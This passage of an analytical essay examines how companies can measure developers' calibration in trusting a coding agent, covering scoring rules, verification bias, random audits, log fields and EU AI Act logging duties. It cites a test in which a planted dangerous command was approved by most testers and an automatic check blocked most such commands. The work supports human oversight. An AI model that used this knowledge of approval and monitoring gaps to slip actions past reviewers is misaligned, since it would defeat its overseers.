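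Some faults also take weeks to appear. In the *Hedwig* survey, 13 of the 21 users worried about subtle bugs that pass review, and 65% of Wu and colleagues' respondents had noticed code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain over time. If only half of the faults have been found when the company calculates its scores, 475 of the 500 changes that the developer rated at 95% will appear correct. She will look perfectly calibrated, although only 450 of the changes are correct. A weather forecast avoids this problem by naming a period, and the developer's forecast could do the same, for example "nobody will find a fault in this change within 60 days". The company would then have to wait 60 days before scoring anything.

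### When the forecaster changes the outcome

Unlike a weather forecaster, a person who interrupts an agent affects the outcome she is predicting. Suppose the developer watches the agent start a task and thinks it has a 30% chance of getting the change right. If she lets it carry on and it fails, her Brier score for that change is 0.09. If she stops it, explains the mistake and gets a correct change, her score is 0.49, which is worse even though she did her job well.

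In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when necessary, most often because it had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%). Suppose our developer steps in on the 200 changes she rated at 50% and repairs all 75 of the bad ones. The log will then count 875 of the 1,000 changes as correct. This 87.5% is the combined accuracy of the developer and the agent, while the agent's own accuracy is still 80%.

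Leaving out the changes she touched doesn't solve the problem. The remaining 800 are all changes she accepted, so we can still see that 84% of them were correct. But we can no longer calculate her hit rate or false-alarm rate, because we don't know how the other 200 would have turned out without her.

Her confidence in the finished work is still easy to score if she states it after her last correction. The event is then "this change, including my corrections, is correct". Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' coding experiment rated their confidence in such joint work. A good score shows that she knows when the work is ready to ship, but shows little about how well she judges the agent.

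The user's interruptions can also be scored. Someone else could review the agent's work at the moments when she stopped it, and at some moments when she let it continue, and decide whether it had already gone wrong. This would give a hit rate and a false-alarm rate for interrupting. In *From Accuracy to Readiness*, Lee (2026) proposes recording when people override an AI as well as how often. Timing matters a great deal with agents, because an interruption after two hours of wasted work may be justified but of little use.

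However, people often interrupt an agent without expecting it to fail. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to sort 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code by cause. In the largest group (32%), users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Sometimes users already had enough help to continue alone (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their minds about what they wanted (5%). Counting all of these as forecasts that the agent was wrong would make users look worse at judging it than they are.

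When the developer interrupts the agent, the company could let a copy carry on from the same point without her, in an isolated environment where it can do no damage. Meteorologists can't rerun the weather in this way. Running several copies would show how often the agent would have succeeded, which is the chance she put at 30%. This takes computing time, and somebody has to check the results, so it is only practical for a sample of tasks. It also doesn't suit tasks in which the agent has to deal with other people or live systems.

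### The tasks people keep for themselves

A log shows an agent's accuracy only on the tasks that people chose to delegate. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers kept a task for themselves if they could do it faster or more easily by hand (59%), if they wanted to understand the problem or practise a skill (51%), or if guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than doing the work (38%). The first and last reasons probably keep many tasks that the agent would have done badly out of the log.

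This kind of selection biased an experiment by METR (2026), which asked developers to submit tasks from their own projects and then randomly allowed or prohibited AI on each one. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided issues that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks where AI helps most, whereas a company's log is more likely to miss those where it helps least.

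Suppose the developer had 1,250 tasks. She gave the agent 1,000, and it got 80% of them right. She kept the other 250, of which the agent would have got 40% right. Its accuracy over all the tasks would be 72%, because it would have got 900 of the 1,250 right. If her manager sees the 80% in the log and tells her to delegate everything, the agent's logged accuracy on similar tasks will fall to about 72%, even though the agent hasn't changed.

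Her choice of what to delegate is also a forecast, and a fairly good one. She delegated 800 of the 900 tasks that the agent could do (89%) and 200 of the 350 that it couldn't (57%), which gives a Peirce skill score of 0.32. None of this skill appears in the log of 1,000 changes. Her choices may lower her scores there, because the tasks left after she removes the riskiest are harder to tell apart. To measure her skill at delegating, the company would have to let the agent try a sample of the tasks she kept.

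Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Calibration*, also treat delegation and intervention as separate kinds of trust behaviour. They plan an experiment in which people give a share of a sorting task to a robot that can sort 20%, 50% or 80% of the pieces in time. The share is a sensible measure there because the robot correctly sorts every piece it reaches. With a coding agent, the share of work delegated has the same weakness as an acceptance rate, since it doesn't show whether the person delegated the right tasks.

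### Forty steps are not forty forecasts

If the agent misunderstands the task at step 3, most of the next 37 steps will probably be wrong as well. A log of individual actions therefore contains much less information than its length suggests. If *m* is the number of steps in each task and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two steps in the same task, then *n* steps are worth about as much as

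n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Suppose a company has 1,000 approved actions from 25 tasks of 40 steps each, and ρ is 0.2. The data are worth only about 114 independent actions. If 80% of the actions were correct, the standard error of that figure is 3.7 percentage points, not the 1.3 points that a simple calculation would give.

Finished changes can depend on each other too, for example when the agent misreads the same project in several tasks. Similarly, a weather forecast that is wrong in one town is usually wrong in the next. *Measuring forecast skill* (Hamill and Juras, 2006) points out that standard statistical tests for tables of counts assume the cases are independent, but forecasts for neighbouring places are not. A company can get more accurate error margins by repeatedly drawing random samples of whole tasks, or whole projects, and recalculating the score each time.

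### Last month's agent

The climate changes slowly enough for meteorologists to pool years of forecasts. An AI company may replace its model every few months, and an agent's accuracy can change on the day of the update. Suppose the developer gives every change the agent makes an 80% chance of being right, while the agent gets 75% right before an update and 85% afterwards. If she gave it equal numbers of changes to make before and after, she looks perfectly calibrated in the pooled log, though she was overconfident in the old version and underconfident in the new one. Her trust lacks temporal specificity, meaning that it didn't change when the agent's accuracy did, and only separate tables for the two versions can show this.

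There is some indirect evidence that people's trust changes more gradually than the models' capabilities. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works in each turn before it stops or the user interrupts it. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The rise was smooth across model releases, and Anthropic argues that it would have come in jumps if it depended only on what the models could do. One suggested cause is that heavy users gradually came to trust the agent more. But people were also giving it more ambitious tasks, and the product was changing, so the figures don't isolate the effect of trust.

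If trust lags behind, people will be miscalibrated for a while after every release, even if they eventually learn the right numbers. Lee's framework includes measures for this problem. One is whether what people have learned about an AI carries over to a new version. Another is whether they treat a failure as a one-off or as a reason to revise their whole view of the system. After an update, a developer who reacts the second way may avoid a type of task that the new model handles well.

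Separate tables each contain less data. With 100 checked changes from a new version that is right about 80% of the time, the standard error of its estimated accuracy is 4 percentage points, too large to detect a modest improvement. Combining results from several developers who use the same version helps estimate the agent's accuracy, but measuring each developer's calibration still requires data from that developer.

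### Two islands

The developer's 1,000 changes could also mix two kinds of work. Suppose 500 are routine edits, 95% of them correct, and 500 are migrations (changes to a database's structure), 65% of them correct. Agent accuracy is still 80%. Before looking at any code, a new reviewer decides to accept every routine edit and check every migration.

| | Edits | Migrations | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
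| Correct changes | 475 | 325 | 800 |
| Incorrect changes | 25 | 175 | 200 |
| Hit rate | 1 | 0 | 0.59 |
| False-alarm rate | 1 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Peirce skill score | 0 | 0 | 0.47 |

Within each type, the reviewer treats correct and incorrect changes exactly the same. But when the types are pooled, the reviewer's Peirce skill score is more than twice the developer's 0.22, and the reviewer's d′ is 1.39, compared with her 0.69.

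Using stated probabilities doesn't solve this problem. If the reviewer says 95% for every edit and 65% for every migration, their pooled Brier score is 0.1375, their skill score is 14%, more than three times the developer's, and their AUC is 0.73. But for edits alone or migrations alone, their skill score is 0 and their AUC is 0.5.

Hamill and Juras warned meteorologists about this effect using an imaginary planet with two small islands. Nobody there could predict the weather, so the best forecast on each island was a random draw from its usual range of temperatures. When the two islands had the same climate, the standard scores correctly showed no skill. As one island became warmer and the other colder, the pooled scores rose, although the forecasts had not improved. The scores were counting the difference between the islands' climates as forecasting skill.

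The effect is large in real forecasts too. Hamill and Juras scored 25 winters of rain forecasts for the United States using the equitable threat score, which is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for random ones. The pooled score was about 0.415. It dropped to about 0.28 when they divided the country into six groups of places by how often heavy rain fell, scored each group separately and took a weighted average.

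Pooling can also weight some types of work more than others. Always forecasting the true success rate gives a Brier score of 0.0475 on edits and 0.2275 on migrations, so migrations count nearly five times as much in a comparison of total Brier scores. A reviewer with a skill score of 20% on migrations and zero on edits would get an overall skill score of 16.5%, even when compared with someone who knows the success rate for each type. A plain average of the two skill scores is 10%.

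A company should therefore calculate the scores separately for each type of task and, if it needs a single figure, average them, weighted by the number of tasks of each type. Hamill and Juras also advise checking that a forecast with no skill scores zero. Here that means scoring an imaginary reviewer who knows only the type of each change. The developer's score of 0.22 might come only from knowing the types, since her pooled record doesn't show whether she read the code or just the labels.

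The pooled skill still has value. If a missed bug costs as much as five checks, the reviewer who sorts by type costs the company 125 units, compared with the developer's 165, so knowing that migrations are risky saves money. But a single line in the company's settings could apply the same rule, so the pooled score is no reason to pay somebody to do it.

Separate scores need more data. There are only 25 incorrect edits, so if a reviewer caught 5 of them, the 20% catch rate would have a standard error of 8 percentage points. The company also can't assume that everyone agrees on which types are risky. Wu and colleagues asked developers how much autonomy they gave their agents in 11 kinds of work. Differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in their answers, while average differences between kinds of work explained only 2%. Individual developers may still give agents more autonomy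 in some kinds of work than in others, but they evidently don't agree on which kinds.

### Why usage figures don't show calibration

Some AI companies publish figures on what their users approve. According to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, new users of Claude Code let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to around 9%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests for permission to act, but rejected 39% of Claude's plans. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off.

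We can't tell whether the 97% reflects blind trust or the 39% healthy scepticism, because neither figure includes outcomes. If 99% of the commands were harmless, approving only 97% could be too cautious. Users may have rejected many plans because they had thought of something better, or because they had described the task badly. The rise in automatic approval could mean that people learned which tasks were safe, or that they grew tired of clicking. Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, which is plausible, but it also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks.

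The same announcement describes an experiment in which the right answer was known. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with a coding agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was using these results to justify a product change, and the testers might have been more careful on their own projects.

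If the testers approved harmless commands as often as ordinary users approve requests, their hit rate was 0.97 and their false-alarm rate 0.864, which gives a d′ of about 0.8 and a c of about −1.5. On this rough calculation, they were slightly better than our developer at telling harmless commands from dangerous ones, but far more inclined to approve both. A warning that made them stricter might then help as much as one that helped them recognise dangerous commands.

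Some recorded approvals may not be human judgments. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a case study of a financial technology start-up, examines agents that act through staff accounts, so the name on an approval doesn't prove that a person looked at the work. It also cites earlier research in which most of the AI-generated code submissions received no human review. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several plans have by default sent each action to the automatic check instead of asking the user. This may well be safer, but it leaves fewer human decisions to score.

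## What would a deployment have to record to compute these scores?

The illustrative example has so far assumed that somebody knows which of the developer's 1,000 changes were correct. A real company usually learns this only about the changes somebody checked. The developer checked 200 and found that 125 (62.5%) were correct. The agent's true accuracy was 80%, but the company can't work that out from her checks because she checked the changes she had doubts about.

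The company can't calculate her false-alarm rate because it knows about only the 75 incorrect changes she caught. The other 125 are among the 800 changes that nobody examined.

If a company relies on bug reports and counts every other accepted change as correct, it will overestimate the developer's skill, and the fewer bugs users report, the larger the error. Suppose users report 25 of the 125 hidden bugs. The company would then conclude that the agent is 90% accurate, that the developer's false-alarm rate is 25% and that her Peirce skill score is 0.61. The true figures are 80%, 62.5% and 0.22.

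### Verification bias

Medical researchers met this problem when they evaluated diagnostic tests. To measure a test's accuracy, they need a more trustworthy procedure, such as a biopsy, to settle whether each patient has the disease. Biopsies are expensive and unpleasant, so doctors order them mainly for patients who look likely to be ill, often because the test was positive. The patients with known outcomes therefore differ from the rest, which distorts the estimate of the test's accuracy. Begg and Greenes described this distortion, now called verification bias, in 1983.

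The developer's decision to check a change resembles a positive test, since it means she suspects a fault. Suppose somebody also examines 80 of her 800 accepted changes, chosen at random, and finds the average number of errors, 12.5. The company now knows the outcomes of 280 changes. If it simply pools them, it gets these results:

| | True value | From the 280 pooled changes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent accuracy | 80% | 69% |
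| Hit rate | 84% | 35% |
| False-alarm rate | 62.5% | 14% |
| d′ | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| c | −0.66 | +0.73 |

d′ hardly changes, because it depends mostly on the ratio of the odds of accepting a correct change to the odds of accepting an incorrect one. Leaving out nine tenths of the acceptances shrinks both odds by the same factor. But c changes sign, so a manager would think the developer was much too suspicious of the agent when she actually leans towards accepting its work.

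Begg and Greenes also proposed a correction. According to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, it uses the pattern of disease among the verified patients, separately for positive and negative tests. For the developer, 15.6% of the examined acceptances were wrong, so the company assumes the same share for all 800 and gets 125 errors. She found the other 75 errors in her own checks. The company can then fill in all four cells of the table and calculate every rate correctly.

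This works only if doctors choose which patients to verify from the test result alone. If they also consider other information about the patients, the shares become biased. The same would happen if a team leader examined the 80 acceptances that looked most suspicious. If 24 of them were wrong, the company would estimate that 240 of the 800 were wrong, almost twice the true number.

### Auditing a random share

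A random draw solves this problem because the company knows how likely it was to examine each change. It can then weight each audited change by the inverse of that chance. If the company audits 80 of the 800 acceptances, each acceptance has a one in ten chance of selection, so each audited change counts as ten. The audit will find 12 or 13 errors on average, which gives an estimate of about 125 errors among the 800.

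One round of audits might find 8 errors, or 17. The estimated share of wrong acceptances, 15.6% on average, has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so a round could easily give an estimate anywhere from 8% to 23%. The developer's Peirce skill score of 0.22 would have a standard error of about 0.06, which is small enough to show that she does better than chance but too large to distinguish her from a colleague who scores 0.30. Cutting the standard error of the error share to 2 points would take about 230 audits.

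The company can audit some changes at a higher rate than others. If it knows the developer's confidence in each change, it could audit 40 of the 500 changes at 95% and 40 of the 300 at 80%. On average it would find 4 errors in the first group, each representing 12.5 errors, and 10 in the second, each representing 7.5. The estimated total is again 125. Without the weights, the company would estimate an error share of 17.5%, from 14 errors in 80 audits. With this plan, the company learns more about the changes at 80%, where better calibration would alter what the developer does.

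The Brier score can use the same weights, with the total weight in each confidence group replacing the number of changes. *Decomposition of the Brier score for weighted forecast‐verification pairs* (Young, 2010) shows how to split the weighted score into its components.

Every accepted change must have some chance of being audited, even a small one. If the company never audits documentation, no weighting can reveal the errors there. The company should also audit a few of the changes the developer checked, because she may have missed errors. If she overlooked 15 of the 75 errors in those changes, she would log 70% of the changes as correct instead of 62.5%.

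Williams (2026) doubts that statistics of this sort can work for AI-generated documents. *From Process to Evidence* studies the rules and guidance on AI in the New York state courts, where Williams works. The one area of legal technology with solid evidence is software that sorts documents by relevance to a lawsuit. There, the set of documents is fixed, people can establish the right answer for a sample at reasonable cost, and the standard to meet is a rate. Williams argues that a generated document is unique, so it isn't a sample from anything, and that checking it can take as much work as writing it again.

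The point about cost is serious, but uniqueness matters less than Williams suggests. The 800 accepted changes are also a fixed set, so a random sample of them gives a valid estimate of how many are wrong, even if no two are alike. Uniqueness makes it risky to assume next month's changes will have the same error rate, particularly if the work or the agent is different.

### What to log

Lee proposes measuring human–AI teamwork from interaction traces, which are records of what people did while using the system. For each case, the trace contains the correct answer, the person's first decision, the AI's output, the person's final decision, any stated confidence, and timestamps or other events. A company with a coding agent needs to record different information, because the developer seldom has a first answer and the correct answer is mostly unknown. It also needs to record how each change came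 to be verified, which Lee's basic record does not include.

| Field | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Task type | Separate scores for routine edits and risky migrations |
| Agent version | Separate scores before and after an update |
| The output itself | A later audit of exactly what the developer accepted |
| What the person saw, such as test results and the agent's summary | Comparing interfaces, and separating poor judgment from missing clues |
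| Any prior answer of the person's own | Measures of how people respond to advice, such as RAIR and RSR |
| Stated confidence, on a random sample of tasks | The Brier score and its components, and the full AUC |
| Decision | Acceptance rates and, once outcomes are known, hit and false-alarm rates |
| Depth and time of review | Separating changes accepted unread from those accepted after a careful reading |
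| Later corrections, with dates | Finding faults that the audit missed or that appeared afterwards |
| Audit verdict, with the severity of any error | The correctness of accepted work, and the cost of mistakes |
| Audit probability | The weights |

The company should record the developer's confidence in a change before she runs any further checks. If she states it after a test has failed, the forecast is much easier. Review time alone doesn't show how thoroughly she reviewed the change, since she may leave it open while she is away. The files she opened and the tests she ran are better evidence, though they don't show how carefully she read.

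The list includes severity because Williams divides the evidence lawyers need into how often a tool fails, how badly it fails, and how likely somebody is to catch the failure. The Brier score treats a misspelled comment and a payment bug as the same event. Williams also wants each result to include the conditions under which it was obtained, including the task, the length and kind of input, and the tool version.

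A "reviewed" checkbox can't replace these fields. Williams describes a law firm where a lawyer filed documents containing invented material even though the firm's written policy required independent verification of an AI tool's output. The policy didn't specify how much verification the task and the tool required.

### Which scores become available

A company could build up its records gradually. In this table, each row adds to the records in the rows above it:

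| The company records | It can calculate |
|---|---|
| Decisions | The acceptance rate |
| What the developer's own checks found | The error rate among the changes she checked |
| Random audits and their probabilities | Agent accuracy, hit rate, false-alarm rate, Peirce skill score, d′ and c |
| The costs of checks and errors | Relative economic value |
| Stated confidence on a random sample of tasks | Brier score, reliability, resolution, expected calibration error and the full AUC |
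| Task type and agent version | All of these for each kind of work and each version |
| The person's own first answer | RAIR, RSR and other measures of response to advice |

Audits make the largest difference. Without them, even a complete record of the developer's confidence would be of little use, because the company would know the outcomes only of the changes she checked, which were those she gave 50% confidence.

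The company also has to plan the confidence questions and the audits together. Suppose it asks for her confidence on a random 200 changes and separately audits a random tenth of the changes she accepts. She would accept about 160 of those 200, and only about 16 of them would be audited. It would do better to draw all 80 audits from those 160. Each accepted change would still have a one in ten chance of an audit, because it would have a one in five chance of a confidence question and then a one in two chance of an audit. With the 40 or so of the 200 that she checked herself, this would give the company about 120 changes with both a stated probability and an outcome.

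Lee suggests that when correct answers are late or expensive, companies may estimate some measures from samples or from proxies, such as how often people disagree with the AI or escalate a case. Samples seem much better, because rare escalation could mean either that the agent is doing well or that the developers aren't paying attention.

Some of Lee's measures also have names that could mislead a company. The *reliance slope* is the Peirce skill score. Lee says a higher value means better calibration, but the slope measures discrimination.

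The *calibration gap* is a bigger problem. It averages the distance between confidence and outcome without squaring it, so people can get a better score by exaggerating their confidence. For the developer's confidence in the agent's changes, the gap is 0.275. It would worsen to 0.296 if she became perfectly calibrated and improve to 0.20 if she said "100%" every time. A company that already records confidence can calculate the Brier score from the same data instead.

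### Small samples and flattering components

With only 120 changes, chance affects the components of the Brier score in a predictable direction. Take the 40 changes at 50% confidence. In the long run, 62.5% of such changes are correct, but in a sample of 40 the share could easily be 55% or 70%. If πₖ is the long-run share for a group and nₖ is the number of changes in it, the average squared gap between stated confidence and observed frequency is

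(fₖ − πₖ)² + πₖ(1 − πₖ)/nₖ

The first term is the developer's real miscalibration. The second comes from chance and makes people look worse calibrated than they are, especially when the groups are small. Chance also pushes the groups' observed frequencies apart, which usually makes people look better at sorting good changes from bad. With the 120 changes, the developer's reliability would average about 0.0091 instead of 0.0051, and her resolution about 0.0146 instead of 0.0119. The Brier score isn't biased, because the uncertainty term is slightly too low on average and the three errors cancel.

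Finer groups make this worse. If she used a slider and the company sorted her answers into ten groups of 12, chance would add about 0.012 to reliability, more than twice its true value.

*A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score* (Ferro and Fricker, 2012) shows that the standard method overestimates the reliability term, underestimates the uncertainty term, and can err in either direction on resolution. For a perfect judge, for example, resolution equals uncertainty, so the method underestimates both. Ferro and Fricker prove that no unbiased decomposition exists, but offer one with smaller biases.

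The correction for reliability estimates the chance term in each group as oₖ(1 − oₖ)/(nₖ − 1) and subtracts it. If 26 of the 40 changes at 50% are correct, their contribution to reliability falls from 0.0045 to 0.0033, close to the true value of 0.0031. The formula fails for a group with only one change, because variation can't be estimated from one outcome. The corrected figures also vary more from sample to sample than the uncorrected figures, and corrected reliability can be negative.

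No correction makes up for too little data. The developer's Brier skill score was about 4%. Its standard error is about 7 percentage points with 120 changes, and still about 3 points with all 1,000 outcomes known. The company would need roughly 1,800 changes with known outcomes for a skill score of 4% to be two standard errors above zero. Her discrimination takes less data to establish. With 1,000 known outcomes, her Peirce skill score of 0.22 has a standard error of only about 0.04.

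Scores for a whole team also have error because people differ. Suppose ten developers review 100 changes each, and their false-alarm rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The average of their rates has a standard error of about 6 points as an estimate for developers in general, however many changes each of them reviews. Treating the team's 200 incorrect changes as independent would give a standard error of about 3 points.

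An analyst can allow for this by resampling whole people, as with whole tasks or projects, and keeping each person's changes and audit weights together. Ten people is a small sample even for this method, so the margins of error will probably still be too narrow. If the company has data on only one developer, it can resample her projects, but it won't learn how much other developers differ from her.

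### Does asking for confidence change the answer?

A developer who has to give a percentage may read the change more carefully than she otherwise would, or she may settle on a number quickly and then defend it. Either way, the scores would measure how she behaves when asked for a percentage, which may differ from how she behaves the rest of the time.

If the company asks about a random 200 of 1,000 changes, it can test whether asking affects her decisions by comparing her acceptance rate on those with her rate on the other 800. The difference has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the company could detect a large effect but not a small one. To find out whether she also judges better when asked, it would need to audit some changes from both groups. The comparison would miss any effect that is the same in both groups, for example if knowing she might be asked made her more careful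 with every change.

If asking improved her judgment, the company might ask every time. It might also accept slightly worse judgment in order to get the data.

### What audits cost, and what auditors miss

In the example, a check takes an hour and an undetected bug wastes five hours. If an audit takes as long as a check, 80 audits take 80 hours, compared with the 200 hours the developer already spends on checks. But the audits also find 12.5 bugs on average. Finding them before they do any damage would save 62.5 hours, so the audits would add only 17.5 hours overall. With 40 audits in each confidence group, they would add 10 hours, because the changes at 80% confidence contain more bugs.

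These sums are less favourable for other kinds of work. Williams points out that errors of omission, such as a controlling precedent missing from a legal brief, leave no trace in the document, so the only way to find them is to redo the work. Code audits have the same problem when the agent forgot to update a second file that nobody mentioned. A company may therefore have to choose between a few deep audits and many shallow ones that miss omissions.

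Auditors will also make mistakes. Suppose they catch 80% of the errors in accepted changes and wrongly condemn 5% of the good ones. They would then report an error share of 16.7%, close to the true 15.6%, but only because the two kinds of mistake happen to cancel almost completely. If the company knows both rates, it can correct the figure:

true share = (reported share − share of good work condemned) / (share of errors caught − share of good work condemned)

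Here that is (16.7% − 5%)/(80% − 5%), or 15.6%. The company could estimate the two rates by slipping some changes with known faults into the audit and having a second auditor repeat part of the work. It should hide the developer's decision and confidence from the auditors, since these might influence them. Including some of the changes she checked keeps the auditors from assuming that she accepted everything they see.

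An AI auditor would be cheaper, but the company would have to measure its mistakes as well. Williams describes a test of AI systems that look for errors in legal citations. The system that caught the most errors found 83% of them, but it flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones. An auditor built on the same model as the agent might also miss the same errors the agent misses.

### Logs as surveillance

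The same records would show an employer how fast each developer works, how often she is wrong and how sure she was at the time. Lee recommends aggregating and anonymising traces where privacy matters. Full anonymity would prevent resampling by person, but replacing each name with a random ID would still allow it. In a team of three, though, people could probably work out which ID belongs to whom.

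The company could limit the harm by showing individual scores only to the person concerned and using team results to improve interfaces and checking rules. A Peirce skill score with a standard error of 0.06 is also too imprecise to rank most colleagues. If the company paid bonuses for high hit rates, people could earn them by accepting everything.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for high-risk AI systems. These include safety components of certain products, and systems used for listed sensitive purposes such as screening job applicants. A coding agent that writes ordinary business software would probably not count as high-risk.

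*Article 12* of the Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works in use. The article specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must include when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. No other kind of system is explicitly required to record who judged its output, and even these logs don't have to show whether that person was right. AAI Institute's *Record keeping*, a guide for engineers, confirms that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record.

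Article 14 of the Act, on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the systems' output. It does not prescribe a way to measure that tendency.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amendment that entered into force six days earlier postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for the listed purposes and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives unfinished technical standards as one reason for the delay. By then only one of the standards supporting the Act's rules for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers quality management.

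The standards on logging are still drafts. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft and its European counterpart had reached the enquiry stage. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists a separate European standard on human oversight, also in development.

The international draft does cover some human decisions. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a German technology association's summary of an earlier version, systems should create log entries during routine operation, during automated monitoring, and when users or operators intervene. But accepting a change unread is not an intervention. A company that logged only interventions might record the developer's 200 checks and leave out her 800 acceptances, and without those it couldn't draw a random sample to audit. The summary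 lists information to log, including error codes, failed operations, escalations, times and, where privacy permits, user IDs. It doesn't mention stated confidence, audit verdicts or audit probabilities. But the draft doesn't impose a fixed format, so a company could add these fields to the same log.
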